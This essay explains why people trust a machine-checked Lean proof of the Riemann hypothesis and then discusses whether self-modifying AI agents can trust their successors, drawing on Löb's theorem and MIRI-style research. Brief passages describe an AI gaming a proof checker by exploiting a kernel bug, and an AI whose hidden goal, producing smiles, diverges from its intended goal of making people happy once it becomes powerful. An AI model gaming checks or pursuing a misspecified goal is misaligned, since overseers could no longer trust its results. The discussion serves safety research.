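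## How people come to trust computer-checked proofs

When mathematicians accept a theorem P because a computer has checked its proof, they see a program accept a file, infer that a certain formal system proves P, and conclude that P is true. The last step relies on an instance of a reflection principle. It used to matter little in practice, because someone had usually read the proof and could vouch for P themselves.

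On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. In a four-page note, he explains that he found the proof working with Claude, an AI model made by his employer, Anthropic (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). No paper sets out the argument in ordinary mathematical prose. Nobody has read all the code, which would take more than six months without a break at one line per second.

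The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof is correct. Mathlib is a library of nearly 300,000 theorems that Lean's users have built up together. The certificate rests on four checks:

1. Mathlib's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is the right one. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same file containing the raw proof.
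3. The code proves that statement and not some similar one. Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file that contains only Mathlib's version.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof.

Together, these checks establish that Lean's logic proves the Riemann hypothesis, without requiring anyone to understand why it is true. By Löb's theorem, Lean's logic can prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable in this logic, then it is true" only if it proves the hypothesis itself. People who haven't followed the proof need some other reason to believe this conditional.

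### Why consistency is enough for the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a Π1 sentence, so people can get from "Lean proves it" to "it is true" without assuming that everything Lean proves is true. Nayebi (2023), in *On the Riemann Hypothesis and Hilbert's Tenth Problem*, presents a version that Martin Davis, Yuri Matiyasevich and Julia Robinson published in 1976. Take the least common multiple of the numbers from 1 to m, for each m below n, and let δ(n) be the product of these multiples. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when, for every whole number n from 1 upwards,

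(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/δ(n) − n²/2)² < 36n³.

For n = 4, the least common multiples are 1, 2 and 6, so δ(4) = 12. The fractions add up to about 3.1, the left side is about 24, and the right side is 2,304. A computer can check any other n in the same way, although δ(n) soon becomes enormous.

If Lean's logic proves the Riemann hypothesis, it can also prove that the inequality holds for every n, because the 1976 theorem that the two are equivalent uses only ordinary analysis. The claim about the inequality is a Π1 statement, and a consistent system has no false Π1 theorems. So if Lean's logic is consistent, the inequality does hold for every n, and the Riemann hypothesis is true. *Undecidability, Chaos and Universality in Arithmetic Terms* (2026) likewise states that if ZFC set theory proves the Riemann hypothesis, then either the hypothesis is true or ZFC is inconsistent.

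We still have to be sure that the formula Lean accepted expresses the Riemann hypothesis, that the checking programs accept only what Lean's logic allows, and that this logic is consistent. Any one of these could be false even if the other two are true, and Gödel's theorem limits only what Lean can prove about the consistency of its logic.

### The formal statement

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the blog post that the four checks come from, gives an example of a theorem stated incorrectly. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. A Lean user might write this for all natural numbers and forget that these include 0 in Lean. The statement is then false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but it still compiles, and the error would only stop a proof of it from compiling.

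Mistakes like this are easy to find when the statement is short. Mathlib's two-line version of the Riemann hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. This statement depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof appeared.

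Other theorems are harder to state. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and according to Xena, nobody is known to claim to have checked them all. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a mistake in the list would probably have made the theorem false. Xena also reports that, of the roughly 290 results OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 have code that doesn't state the main theorem of the accompanying paper.

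### The checking program

Lean's logic is a type theory, in which every expression has a type. A statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the expression has that type. A small program called the kernel does this, and bugs elsewhere in Lean cannot make it accept a false theorem.

In July 2026 the kernel turned out to have a bug too. The Collatz conjecture states that repeating the rule "halve an even number; triple an odd number and add 1" always leads to 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with the help of AI, which Lean accepted. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel dropped certain parts of a definition before checking their types,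 so an expression with the wrong type could pass. He stresses that the mistake was in the program and not in the logic. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report.

While the bug existed, though, the sentences that the kernel would accept were inconsistent. Its users still proved true theorems, because triggering the bug required sending the kernel an unusual definition directly, which ordinary work doesn't involve. Lucas took people's selectiveness about what they assert as a sign that they are consistent, but Lean's output was just as selective even though its kernel would have accepted a proof of any statement.

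The usual protection against such bugs is to check each proof with several kernels written by different people. This nearly failed for the Collatz file, which also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, because that version had an unrelated bug that the file happened to exploit too. The current version of nanoda had already fixed that bug. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, describes another worry from that summer, that AI systems asked for a difficult proof might look for a kernel bug instead. He had seen no AI system do this without being asked to, but thought the only real remedy was a checker proven never to accept a false theorem.

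### A checker with a consistency proof

Breitner's checker is called con-leche. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Claude wrote both the program and the proof that it is consistent, under Breitner's close supervision. Both are in Lean, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof.

The proof translates Lean's types into sets. Whenever con-leche accepts that an expression has a certain type, the set for the expression is a member of the set for the type. A true statement becomes a set with one member, and a false statement becomes the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of 0 = 1, the set for that proof would therefore be a member of the empty set, which has no members.

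The translation needs a set theory with enough sets. Call this theory T, and let C be the sentence "con-leche never accepts a proof of 0 = 1". What Lean proves is

Con(T) → C.

Gödel's second theorem explains why the proof of C assumes Con(T). Con-leche is supposed to accept every valid Lean proof, so C amounts to the statement that Lean's logic is consistent. If Lean's logic proved C without assuming Con(T), it would prove its own consistency, and so be inconsistent. If Lean's logic is consistent, it can't prove Con(T) either, because C would follow immediately.

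This also shows that T has to be stronger than ZFC, since Lean's logic proves that ZFC is consistent. Carneiro (2026) shows in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* that a small part of that logic is enough to prove ZF consistent. Lean sorts its types into an endless series of levels, called universes. Carneiro's proof uses only the two lowest levels above the level of statements, and the law that every statement is either true or false. It doesn't use the axiom of choice, which logicians had expected to be essential.

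The consistency proof for con-leche, which Lean's kernel checked, is about whether a program follows the rules of Lean's logic. The consistency of the logic itself is already assumed, as Con(T). If the proof were meant to show that the logic is consistent, trusting con-leche because the kernel checked the proof would be like Roxanne reading her fuel gauge twice. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) makes this distinction in reply to the mistaken view that nobody can verify a proof checker in its own logic. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent a system from proving that some code implements its rules correctly. A kernel bug could still have let through a false proof about con-leche, but only if the proof exploited that bug, and people can recheck the proof with nanoda.

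The proof also doesn't cover bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a different programming language, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same procedure. The two languages' compilers are unlikely to share a bug. A third checker, Carneiro's lean4lean, is also written in Lean. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) reports that the attempt to verify it had already uncovered one kernel bug. Lean4lean copied the official kernel closely enough to share the July bug, though de Moura expects that finishing the verification would have exposed it. In early December Breitner had heard that AI had completed the missing theory for lean4lean, but nobody had published it.

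Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded the checkers' results on the day of Alpöge's release. Nanoda accepted the full proof after 28 minutes, and the newest version of con-leche accepted it in just over three. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they didn't support one kind of definition it uses. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because anyone can add an axiom to a Lean file, and a proof that assumed the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom would pass every kernel.

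### What Lean's theorems about numbers mean in set theory

Consistency alone would not guarantee that every theorem is true. The twin prime conjecture states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. It isn't known to be equivalent to any Π1 sentence, and if it is false, there may be no calculation that shows it. A consistent logic might therefore prove the conjecture even if it is false, just as the system S proves ¬Con(PA).

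Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, imagine a mathematician who has a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture and accepts ZFC and the existence of infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. The mathematician knows from earlier work by Benjamin Werner and by Carneiro that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if that set theory is. But ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) is also consistent if and only if ZFC is, and if ZFC is consistent, ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) proves the false statement that ZFC is inconsistent. So the mathematician can't tell from the earlier work whether to believe the twin prime conjecture.

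Bresolin and Mamino show that Lean's logic and ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals prove the same sentences of second-order arithmetic, which can refer to whole numbers and to sets of them. Lean proves every such sentence that the set theory proves because Lean contains a model of the set theory whose whole numbers match Lean's own. Conversely, Carneiro's translation of types into sets turns Lean's numbers into the usual numbers of set theory, so the set theory proves every such sentence that Lean proves. Anyone who thinks this set theory is right about numbers therefore has to think the same of Lean.

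The theorem holds if "infinitely many" means an endless list of axioms: there is at least one inaccessible cardinal, there are at least two, and so on. Any proof uses only finitely many of these. A single axiom stating that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals would be stronger. It would provide sets for all of Lean's universes at once, so ZFC with that axiom would prove that Lean's logic is consistent. This is a statement about whole numbers that Lean's logic can't prove, so the two systems would no longer prove the same statements of that kind.

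A proof in Lean also uses only finitely many universes. The two translations imply that, for each number n, Lean's logic can prove that its part with n universes is consistent, by constructing a model in a higher universe. This includes the part that Alpöge's proof uses. Lean's logic can't prove the general statement that, for every n, the part with n universes is consistent. Similarly, PA can prove that each of the limited fragments in Artemov's selector proofs is consistent, but not the general statement that they all are. A doubter gains little from Lean's consistency proofs, since each one uses more universes than the part it is about.

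### Earlier self-verifications

In 2006, twenty years before Con-leche, John Harrison used the proof assistant HOL Light to verify its own kernel. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) explains that Harrison got around Gödel's theorem by giving two versions of the proof. One uses ordinary HOL Light to verify a weaker logic without the axiom of infinity, which states that there are infinitely many objects. The other verifies the full logic, but uses HOL Light with an extra axiom that provides a very large collection of objects. Mark Adams later imported the proofs into a separate system, HOL Zero, which checked them again.

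In *HOL in HOL*, Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026) used a related proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, to examine where the extra assumption becomes necessary. Without the axiom of infinity, the logic has a model with a single object and two truth values, true and false. There are finitely many functions between these, and finitely many between those functions, so every collection in the model is finite. Everything the logic proves is true in the model, and 0 = 1 is not, so the logic is consistent. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent this proof because a logic with such a model can't express arithmetic.

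We can then add the axioms "there are at least two objects", "there are at least three objects" and so on. The consistency proof still works, because a contradiction could use only finitely many of these axioms, and some finite model satisfies those. But suppose we add an axiom that some function sends different objects to different objects and still misses at least one. Adding 1 does this on the whole numbers, but no function does it on a finite collection, so the axiom has no finite model. With it, the logic can express arithmetic. If we also add the axiom of choice, the logic is as strong as the core of Isabelle/HOL's own logic, so Isabelle/HOL can't prove it consistent. Benzmüller and Kirchner therefore assume a larger collection of sets. They need few, all within finitely many power-set steps above the whole numbers and far below the first inaccessible cardinal.

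In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar turned such a verification into a working rule of inference. They showed how to derive P from a theorem of the form "HOL proves P" in the proof assistant HOL4, assuming that a large cardinal exists. The assumption provides a model of HOL inside HOL4, and they ensured that P means the same in the model as outside it. This is a mechanical version of the step from F to F′. The extended system can make this inference for proofs in HOL without the large cardinal, but Löb's theorem still prevents it from doing the same for its own proofs.

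### Machine proofs and the arguments of Lucas and Penrose

Penrose holds that mathematical understanding is more than computation. Feferman also doubted that mathematicians work like machines, since they don't generate every possible proof until the right one appears. Computers don't have to work that way either. Listing strings of symbols would not reach a proof of even a few dozen lines in the lifetime of the universe, let alone one of 17 million. A program that helps to find such a proof must have some way of selecting ideas worth trying. This selection does what insight was supposed to do, and it runs on ordinary computers, though people may not want to call it insight.

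The strength of this evidence depends on how much of the work the program did. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credits the solution to Claude, while Alpöge's note describes working together with it. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced in September 2026 is a different kind of evidence, because human mathematicians had found the proof in the 1990s. The AI had to fill in the many steps that arguments written for experts leave out, which is a large part of what teachers mean by understanding a proof. In 11 days it produced 13 million lines that a kernel accepted. By comparison, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, has about 500,000 lines and took people about 20 years of combined work.

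So it is now much harder to argue that computation can't produce serious mathematics. But Lucas claimed only that each machine can't prove some truth that a mind can see. A machine that can prove the Riemann hypothesis still can't prove its own Gödel sentence if its output is a consistent formal system. The new proofs also don't show that K = F for some F. An idealised mind with unlimited time could have found and read all 17 million lines, so if it accepts the axioms behind Lean, the Riemann hypothesis was in K before any computer proved it.

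The certification shows what mathematicians do when they need to know that a powerful system is consistent. A machine proved that C follows from Con(T), and people believe Con(T) for the same kinds of reasons they believe ZFC is consistent, though with somewhat less confidence. On Lucas's account, a mind should have the advantage here, since Lean's logic can't prove C and a person can supposedly see that it is true. But a program that had Con(T) as an axiom could also conclude C.

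The proof also settled Koellner's example. PA + RH is consistent because the Riemann hypothesis is true, so a mathematician can now confidently assert the theory's Gödel sentence, as Lucas's contest requires. But the mathematician can do this only because a computer checked a proof that no person has read.

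## Whether human self-trust shows that self-trusting machines are possible

People accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 without having to trust the reasoning that produced it, because other programs had checked the proof. A machine that redesigns itself may have no outside checker. It would then have to decide in advance whether to rely on its later version's reasoning. Löb's theorem seems to rule out relying on it, but people decide to rely on their own future reasoning every day, and some researchers conclude that machines could too.

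In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, and Marcello Herreshoff raised the problem for machines. They considered an agent that takes an action only if it can prove in F that the action is safe. Suppose the agent is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same F. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because a more capable successor will think of actions that the agent can't foresee. So it has to argue generally that the successor will do X only if F proves that X is safe, and that X will therefore be safe. The last step has the form □P → P, and by Löb's theorem F proves this only for actions that it already proves safe. The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system, if F proves that system sound, but that successor then needs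 a still weaker system for its own successor, and so on.

### The argument from people

Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning, objected in an online discussion in 2013 that people predict their own future behaviour perfectly well despite Löb's theorem. He had seen no argument that AI should be different. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. People rely on conclusions that they will reach only later.
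2. People are physical systems, and a computer could imitate them.
3. In relying on their later conclusions, people trust their own reasoning in the way that the agent needs to trust its successor's.
4. They are right to do so.

It follows that a machine could justifiably have the trust the agent needs. If we describe people's self-trust modestly, we can easily show that they have it and that it is reasonable, but a more modest description helps the agent less.

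People rely on their later reasoning. A mathematician who starts a proof with ten lemmas expects to be able to judge the tenth when they get to it. But people also guard against their later selves, by putting the alarm clock out of reach or giving a friend their car keys before a party. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define trust in a way that covers both cases: one decision-maker trusts another, or its own later self, if it would not prefer to modify the other given the chance. They add that this definition only makes sense relative to a particular set of possible modifications.

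People can change very little about how they think, so the fact that they rarely interfere with their later selves is weak evidence about what they would do if they could edit their own brains. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky put humans at about 2 on a scale of self-modification from 0 (a bacterium) to 10 (a superintelligent machine).

Anyone persuaded by Lucas or Penrose will deny the premise that a computer could imitate people. Their arguments fail, but that doesn't show that the premise is true. Its main support is scientific, since nobody has found a brain process that a computer is known to be unable to simulate. The computer would also only have to match what real people do in a lifetime, not everything the idealised mind could prove. Rejecting the premise doesn't explain how people can trust themselves, because McCullough's non-computable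 reasoner faces the same limit as a machine.

### Whether people solve the agent's problem or avoid it

Steinhardt thought that human reasoning was nowhere near meeting the conditions of Löb's theorem, which made the theorem a strange place to start. Benja Fallenstein, who worked on the problem with MIRI, agreed that ordinary human reasoning doesn't run into it. Someone who leaves a calculation until tomorrow only has to think they will probably get it right. But the agent has to accept, for every action its successor might take, that the action is safe if the successor proves it safe. So the premise that people already have the trust the agent needs is false if the agent needs certainty. The argument can still succeed if high probability is enough.

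Steinhardt's second example was program analysis, in which one program checks another for one kind of error, such as using memory before allocating it. The analyser can report that the program is free of the error, report a counterexample, or stop without an answer. Because it may stop without an answer, it doesn't conflict with Turing's halting theorem, and it can analyse its own code like any other program's. A self-modifying AI could work the same way, rejecting any change it can't verify and looking for changes that are easy to verify.

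This works when the AI can follow the consequences of a change in detail, as people did with AI help when they verified con-leche. Fallenstein replied that it doesn't cover a long series of successors. The first AI would have to approve a process leading to a millionth AI, which might use design principles the first couldn't understand. Its only argument that the millionth is safe would be that the one before it builds only safe successors, and so on back to the start. Each step assumes that whatever the next AI proves safe really is safe.

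Another participant in these discussions suggested that the agent need only prove "if I am reliable, then my successor is reliable." The agent may well be able to prove this, but it can act on the conclusion that its successor is reliable only if it also accepts that it is reliable itself. Adding the soundness of F as an axiom gives a stronger system, F′, which has the same problem.

### How reliable each change has to be

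Fallenstein's main reply was that ordinary human confidence is too weak for the task. Suppose a computer simulates Steinhardt's brain, and the simulated Steinhardt tries to become far more intelligent without changing his values. He considers billions of mostly small changes to himself and checks each one by careful human reasoning. Fallenstein expected that he would reject most of the changes because he couldn't be sure enough of them, or else he would end up with different values or stop functioning.

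If each change is safe with probability 0.999, and the risks are independent, the probability that 1,000 changes are all safe is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The table gives this probability for other numbers of changes and levels of reliability.

| Reliability of each change | All 1,000 safe | All 10,000 safe | All 1,000,000 safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
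| 99.999% | 99% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 99.99999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 90% |

To have a 99 per cent chance of getting through a billion changes, the simulated Steinhardt would have to keep the risk from each one to about one in 100 billion. People rarely have grounds for that much confidence in anything they have worked out informally.

The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, that they stay the same size, and that nobody can repair a mistake, none of which has to be true. Suppose each change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong, but the system detects and reverses 99 per cent of its mistakes before making the next change. The risk of a lasting mistake is then 1 in 100,000 per change, and the chance of getting through 1,000 changes without one rises from 37 to 99 per cent. Or suppose the first change has a risk of 0.1 per cent and each later change has half the risk of the one before.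 The risks add up to less than 0.2 per cent, however long the series continues.

Yudkowsky doubted that a system could repair the most important mistakes. In the conversation that Open Philanthropy published, he distinguished errors in an AI's beliefs from errors in its goals. An AI that believes things fall upwards will make bad predictions, which the healthy parts of the system can detect. If a faulty change alters a tenth of its goals, no prediction fails, and the remaining goals give it no sign that anything is wrong. This is a good reason to treat changes to goals differently from other changes, though a weaker one if people or other machines are watching from outside and can still intervene.

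Proof appeals to Yudkowsky because many proofs can share a single risk of error. If the formal system F is sound, a million proofs in F all have true conclusions, so the risk that F is unsound counts only once. He wanted the core of self-modification to work like this, so that each change would not add a separate chance of error.

But a proof can only show that a change is safe according to a formal definition of safety, and the program that checks the proofs may have a bug, as Lean's kernel did in July 2026. Yudkowsky thought that logic describes the outside world badly, and hoped for proofs about the AI's reasoning, not about its environment. Fallenstein's reply therefore shows that 99.9 per cent reliability isn't enough for a long series of changes with independent, permanent errors, but not that formal proof is the only way to do better.

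### Whether people are right to trust themselves

One reason people can rely on their later reasoning is that they have reasoned successfully for a long time. They have checked many calculations against the world and against one another's work, so their record is better than the one Roxanne compiled from her fuel gauge. That record is also evidence about their later reasoning, because a person's brain tomorrow will be very much like their brain today.

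The record may not be good evidence about a redesigned successor. In the same conversation, Yudkowsky said that after 1,000 successful independent draws from the same barrel, he would trust the next draw to have less than a one in 1,000 chance of failing. Ten thousand successful tests in a simulation don't support the same conclusion about the real world, because the circumstances have changed.

His example was an AI that makes people happy, though its real goal is to make them smile. As long as it can only produce smiles by making people happy, it passes every test. Once it is powerful enough to produce smiling faces directly, it no longer makes anyone happy. Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who was also present, thought an AI with such a crude goal would be too dysfunctional to become that powerful. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would understand the difference between smiles and happiness,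 but its programmers would have misunderstood its goal.

Trust in other reasoners can also be unfounded. Fallenstein imagined a mathematician who believes a theorem because her thesis adviser proved it. The adviser's proof is that her own adviser had proved it, and so on back through an infinite past. Each has checked that the previous one reasons by the same standards, but nobody has proved the theorem itself. Human trust is reasonable partly because real chains of testimony end with someone who worked out the proof. If F could prove □P → P for every P, a reasoner could accept P merely because an equally good reasoner had accepted it, which is the same kind of empty support. Löb's theorem therefore rules out such support, as we should want, but it also rules out the harmless trust that the agent was looking for.

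Even if the argument from human self-trust succeeds, it doesn't show how to design a self-trusting machine. A simulated brain would trust itself as much as the original did, with the same weaknesses, and nobody would need to understand why its trust was reasonable. Paul Christiano, another participant in the 2013 exchange, made a similar point in reply to Steinhardt. He said that people do judge that their decisions are good because their beliefs match reality, but that no formal theory yet captured this way of reasoning, and that people's ability to do it was no reason to stop looking for one.

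The two sides were closer than they seemed. Yudkowsky told Steinhardt that Löb's theorem was "not a big obstacle to AI" and that a successful theory of AI might never encounter it. He valued the problem because it was precise enough for other people to work on. Steinhardt had assumed Yudkowsky meant that the theorem was a small obstacle, not that it might be no obstacle at all.

### Probabilistic reflection

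Formal results can show that some kinds of self-trust are possible without assuming anything about people. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced one, by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that arithmetic can't define its own truth. They replaced truth with probability. Let Pr(P) be the probability that a reasoner gives to P, and let the reasoner's language contain the symbol Pr, so that it can have opinions about its own opinions. The condition they proved possible is that, for every sentence P and all fractions a and b,

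if a < Pr(P) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(P) < b") = 1.

If the reasoner gives P a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, it is certain that its probability for P lies in that range. The diagonal lemma still produces awkward sentences, such as M, which is equivalent to "Pr(M) is below ½".

- If Pr(M) were below ½, the reasoner would be certain of this. But this is what M states, so Pr(M) would be 1.
- If Pr(M) were above ½, the reasoner would be certain of that, and so certain that M is false. Pr(M) would then be 0.
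- So Pr(M) is exactly ½.

This is consistent because the condition doesn't require the reasoner to know exact values. The reasoner is certain that Pr(M) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and between any closer limits on either side of ½, but thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that Pr(M) is below ½. According to Yudkowsky, Christiano took this to show that truth is undefinable only if we demand infinite precision.

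The reasoner has to give up ω-consistency as well as precision. Let E be a sentence equivalent to "Pr(E) is below 1". If Pr(E) were below 1, the reasoner would be certain of this and therefore of E, so Pr(E) would be 1. Pr(E) is therefore 1, and the reasoner is certain of E, which is false. This means it is certain that Pr(E) is below 1, but for each whole number n it is also certain that Pr(E) is above 1 − 1/n. Its beliefs are therefore ω-inconsistent, like Gorbow's theory KT, and can't all be true of the ordinary whole numbers.

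The reasoner can also prove that if its probabilities are coherent and satisfy the condition, then Pr(E) is 1 and E is false. Since it is certain of E, it must give probability 0 to the claim that its probabilities are coherent and satisfy the condition. So it has the property but can't believe that it does, much as a sound F can't prove that it is sound.

This is quite different from human self-trust. The condition requires a reasoner to know how confident it is, but a reasoner could satisfy it and still be wrong about almost everything outside mathematics. Pr is also a single, finished set of opinions, so the reasoner has no later self to trust. People know their own confidence only roughly, and they change their minds. The existence proof uses a fixed-point theorem and gives no method for finding Pr. No program could compute Pr, because it assigns probability 1 to every consequence of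 its axioms, including those that nobody will ever derive.

### Self-trust in logical induction

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, most of them at MIRI, came closer in 2016 with a program called a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day as it finds more proofs. They treat these probabilities as prices. If the inductor gives a statement P a probability of 0.7, anyone can pay or receive 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if P is true. The inductor has to set its prices so that no trader following an efficient program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

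One consequence is a form of self-trust. Suppose that today the inductor considers the possibility that on some later day it will give P a probability above 0.9. On that supposition, it should already give P a probability of at least about 0.9 today. In general, for a later day m and a probability p,

Pr today(P, supposing that Pr on day m of P is above p) ≥ p, approximately.

This follows from the trading rule. Imagine the inductor priced the ticket at only 70 cents on the supposition that the later price would be above 90. A trader could buy it today, with a refund if the later price turned out lower, and otherwise sell it on day m for at least 20 cents more. If such opportunities kept coming up, the trader's profits would grow without limit, which the definition forbids. The inductor's trust in its later self therefore comes from the same requirement that makes its probabilities reasonable,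 so nobody has to add that trust as an axiom.

Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because high probability doesn't obey the derivability conditions. Small risks of error add up when a conclusion depends on several statements, as in the preface paradox. Sentences such as M don't cause a contradiction either. The inductor's prices for sentences stating that their own price today is below 50 cents approach 50 cents over time.

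People do something similar when they leave a calculation until tomorrow. They don't know what the answer will be and accept that it might be wrong, but they expect to be better informed by then. The inductor's confidence in PA is also fairly human. It becomes confident that PA has no proof of a contradiction within a given length, even if that limit grows very quickly, but if PA is consistent, it never becomes certain of Con(PA).

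But the guarantee holds only in the long run, and the theorem gives no bound on how long the inductor must run before its self-trust is accurate to within, say, 1 per cent. The algorithm is also much too slow to use. And the inductor trusts later stages of the same program, whereas Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent has to judge a redesigned successor. This kind of self-trust also doesn't solve the problem shown by Fallenstein's arithmetic, because an inductor that was 99.9 per cent sure that each of 1,000 independent changes was safe should give only a 37 per cent chance that they all are.

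### Trusting a later decision

In 2025, Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport returned to the question of successors, asking when an agent would have no reason to modify itself. Their agents choose the action they expect to have the best results, so they don't need a proof that it is safe. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he hadn't shown that such agents would leave themselves unmodified.

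Their simplest result concerns an agent that decides at the start what it will do in every possible situation. They assume the world rewards the agent only for its outward behaviour, not for how it thinks. Suppose that in one plan the agent rewires its circuits with a soldering iron so that it will later act differently. In another plan, it only pretends to rewire them and later acts in that same new way. The two plans look the same from outside, so they have the same expected results, and the agent never needs to prefer the rewiring.

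Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision, so it never has to trust a later one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had required that an agent be able to trust a successor whose choices it can't predict.

An agent that makes each decision separately can fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose we ask it twice to press a red or a green button, and erase its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a probability q that it presses red on the other occasion, pressing red is worth 5q dollars on average and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q). So if q is above two thirds, it presses red, even though it would get more by pressing green both times. Such an agent has a good reason to modify itself.

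To prove that the agent won't want to modify itself, Demski and colleagues must assume that it never gets into such situations. They concede that this makes its self-trust depend on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". They then try more detailed assumptions, the most important of which is roughly that the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving a later choice to its later judgment as by fixing that choice now. The agent still needs faith in itself, but that faith is now about particular pairs of decisions.

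A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent to be somewhat wrong about its later choice. The proof uses the assumption about later choices only once, so an error in it makes self-modification look better by at most the size of the error. This alone doesn't guarantee that the agent won't modify itself. The error also has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, for all the available modifications together. Otherwise the agent might still prefer a modification whose effects it had learned little about.

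People seem to make much the same assumption when they put off a decision until they know more: that they will decide well later. They usually can't prove this, and rely on experience of how good their judgment is. Whether a machine could reasonably do the same depends on how well it knows its own reliability, which researchers can test in existing AI systems.

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked language models for the probability that their own answers were correct. The larger models' estimates were close to their success rates on many types of question, but less accurate on unfamiliar types of task. OpenAI reported in 2023 that its model GPT-4 was well calibrated after its initial training, and less so after further training to make it a better assistant. These results show that a machine can estimate its own reliability fairly well without proving anything about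 itself, and that changing the machine can make its estimates worse. They are poor evidence about how well current models judge themselves, because current models are far more capable.

A machine that judged its own reliability correctly could tell when to stop modifying itself. If it gave each of 1,000 independent changes a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct, it could calculate that there was a 63 per cent chance of at least one mistake, and then make fewer changes or ask someone else to check them. Accurate estimates would not make self-modification safe, though, and Panigrahy and Sharan's program shows that even a calibrated system can't answer every question about programs that depend on its own output.
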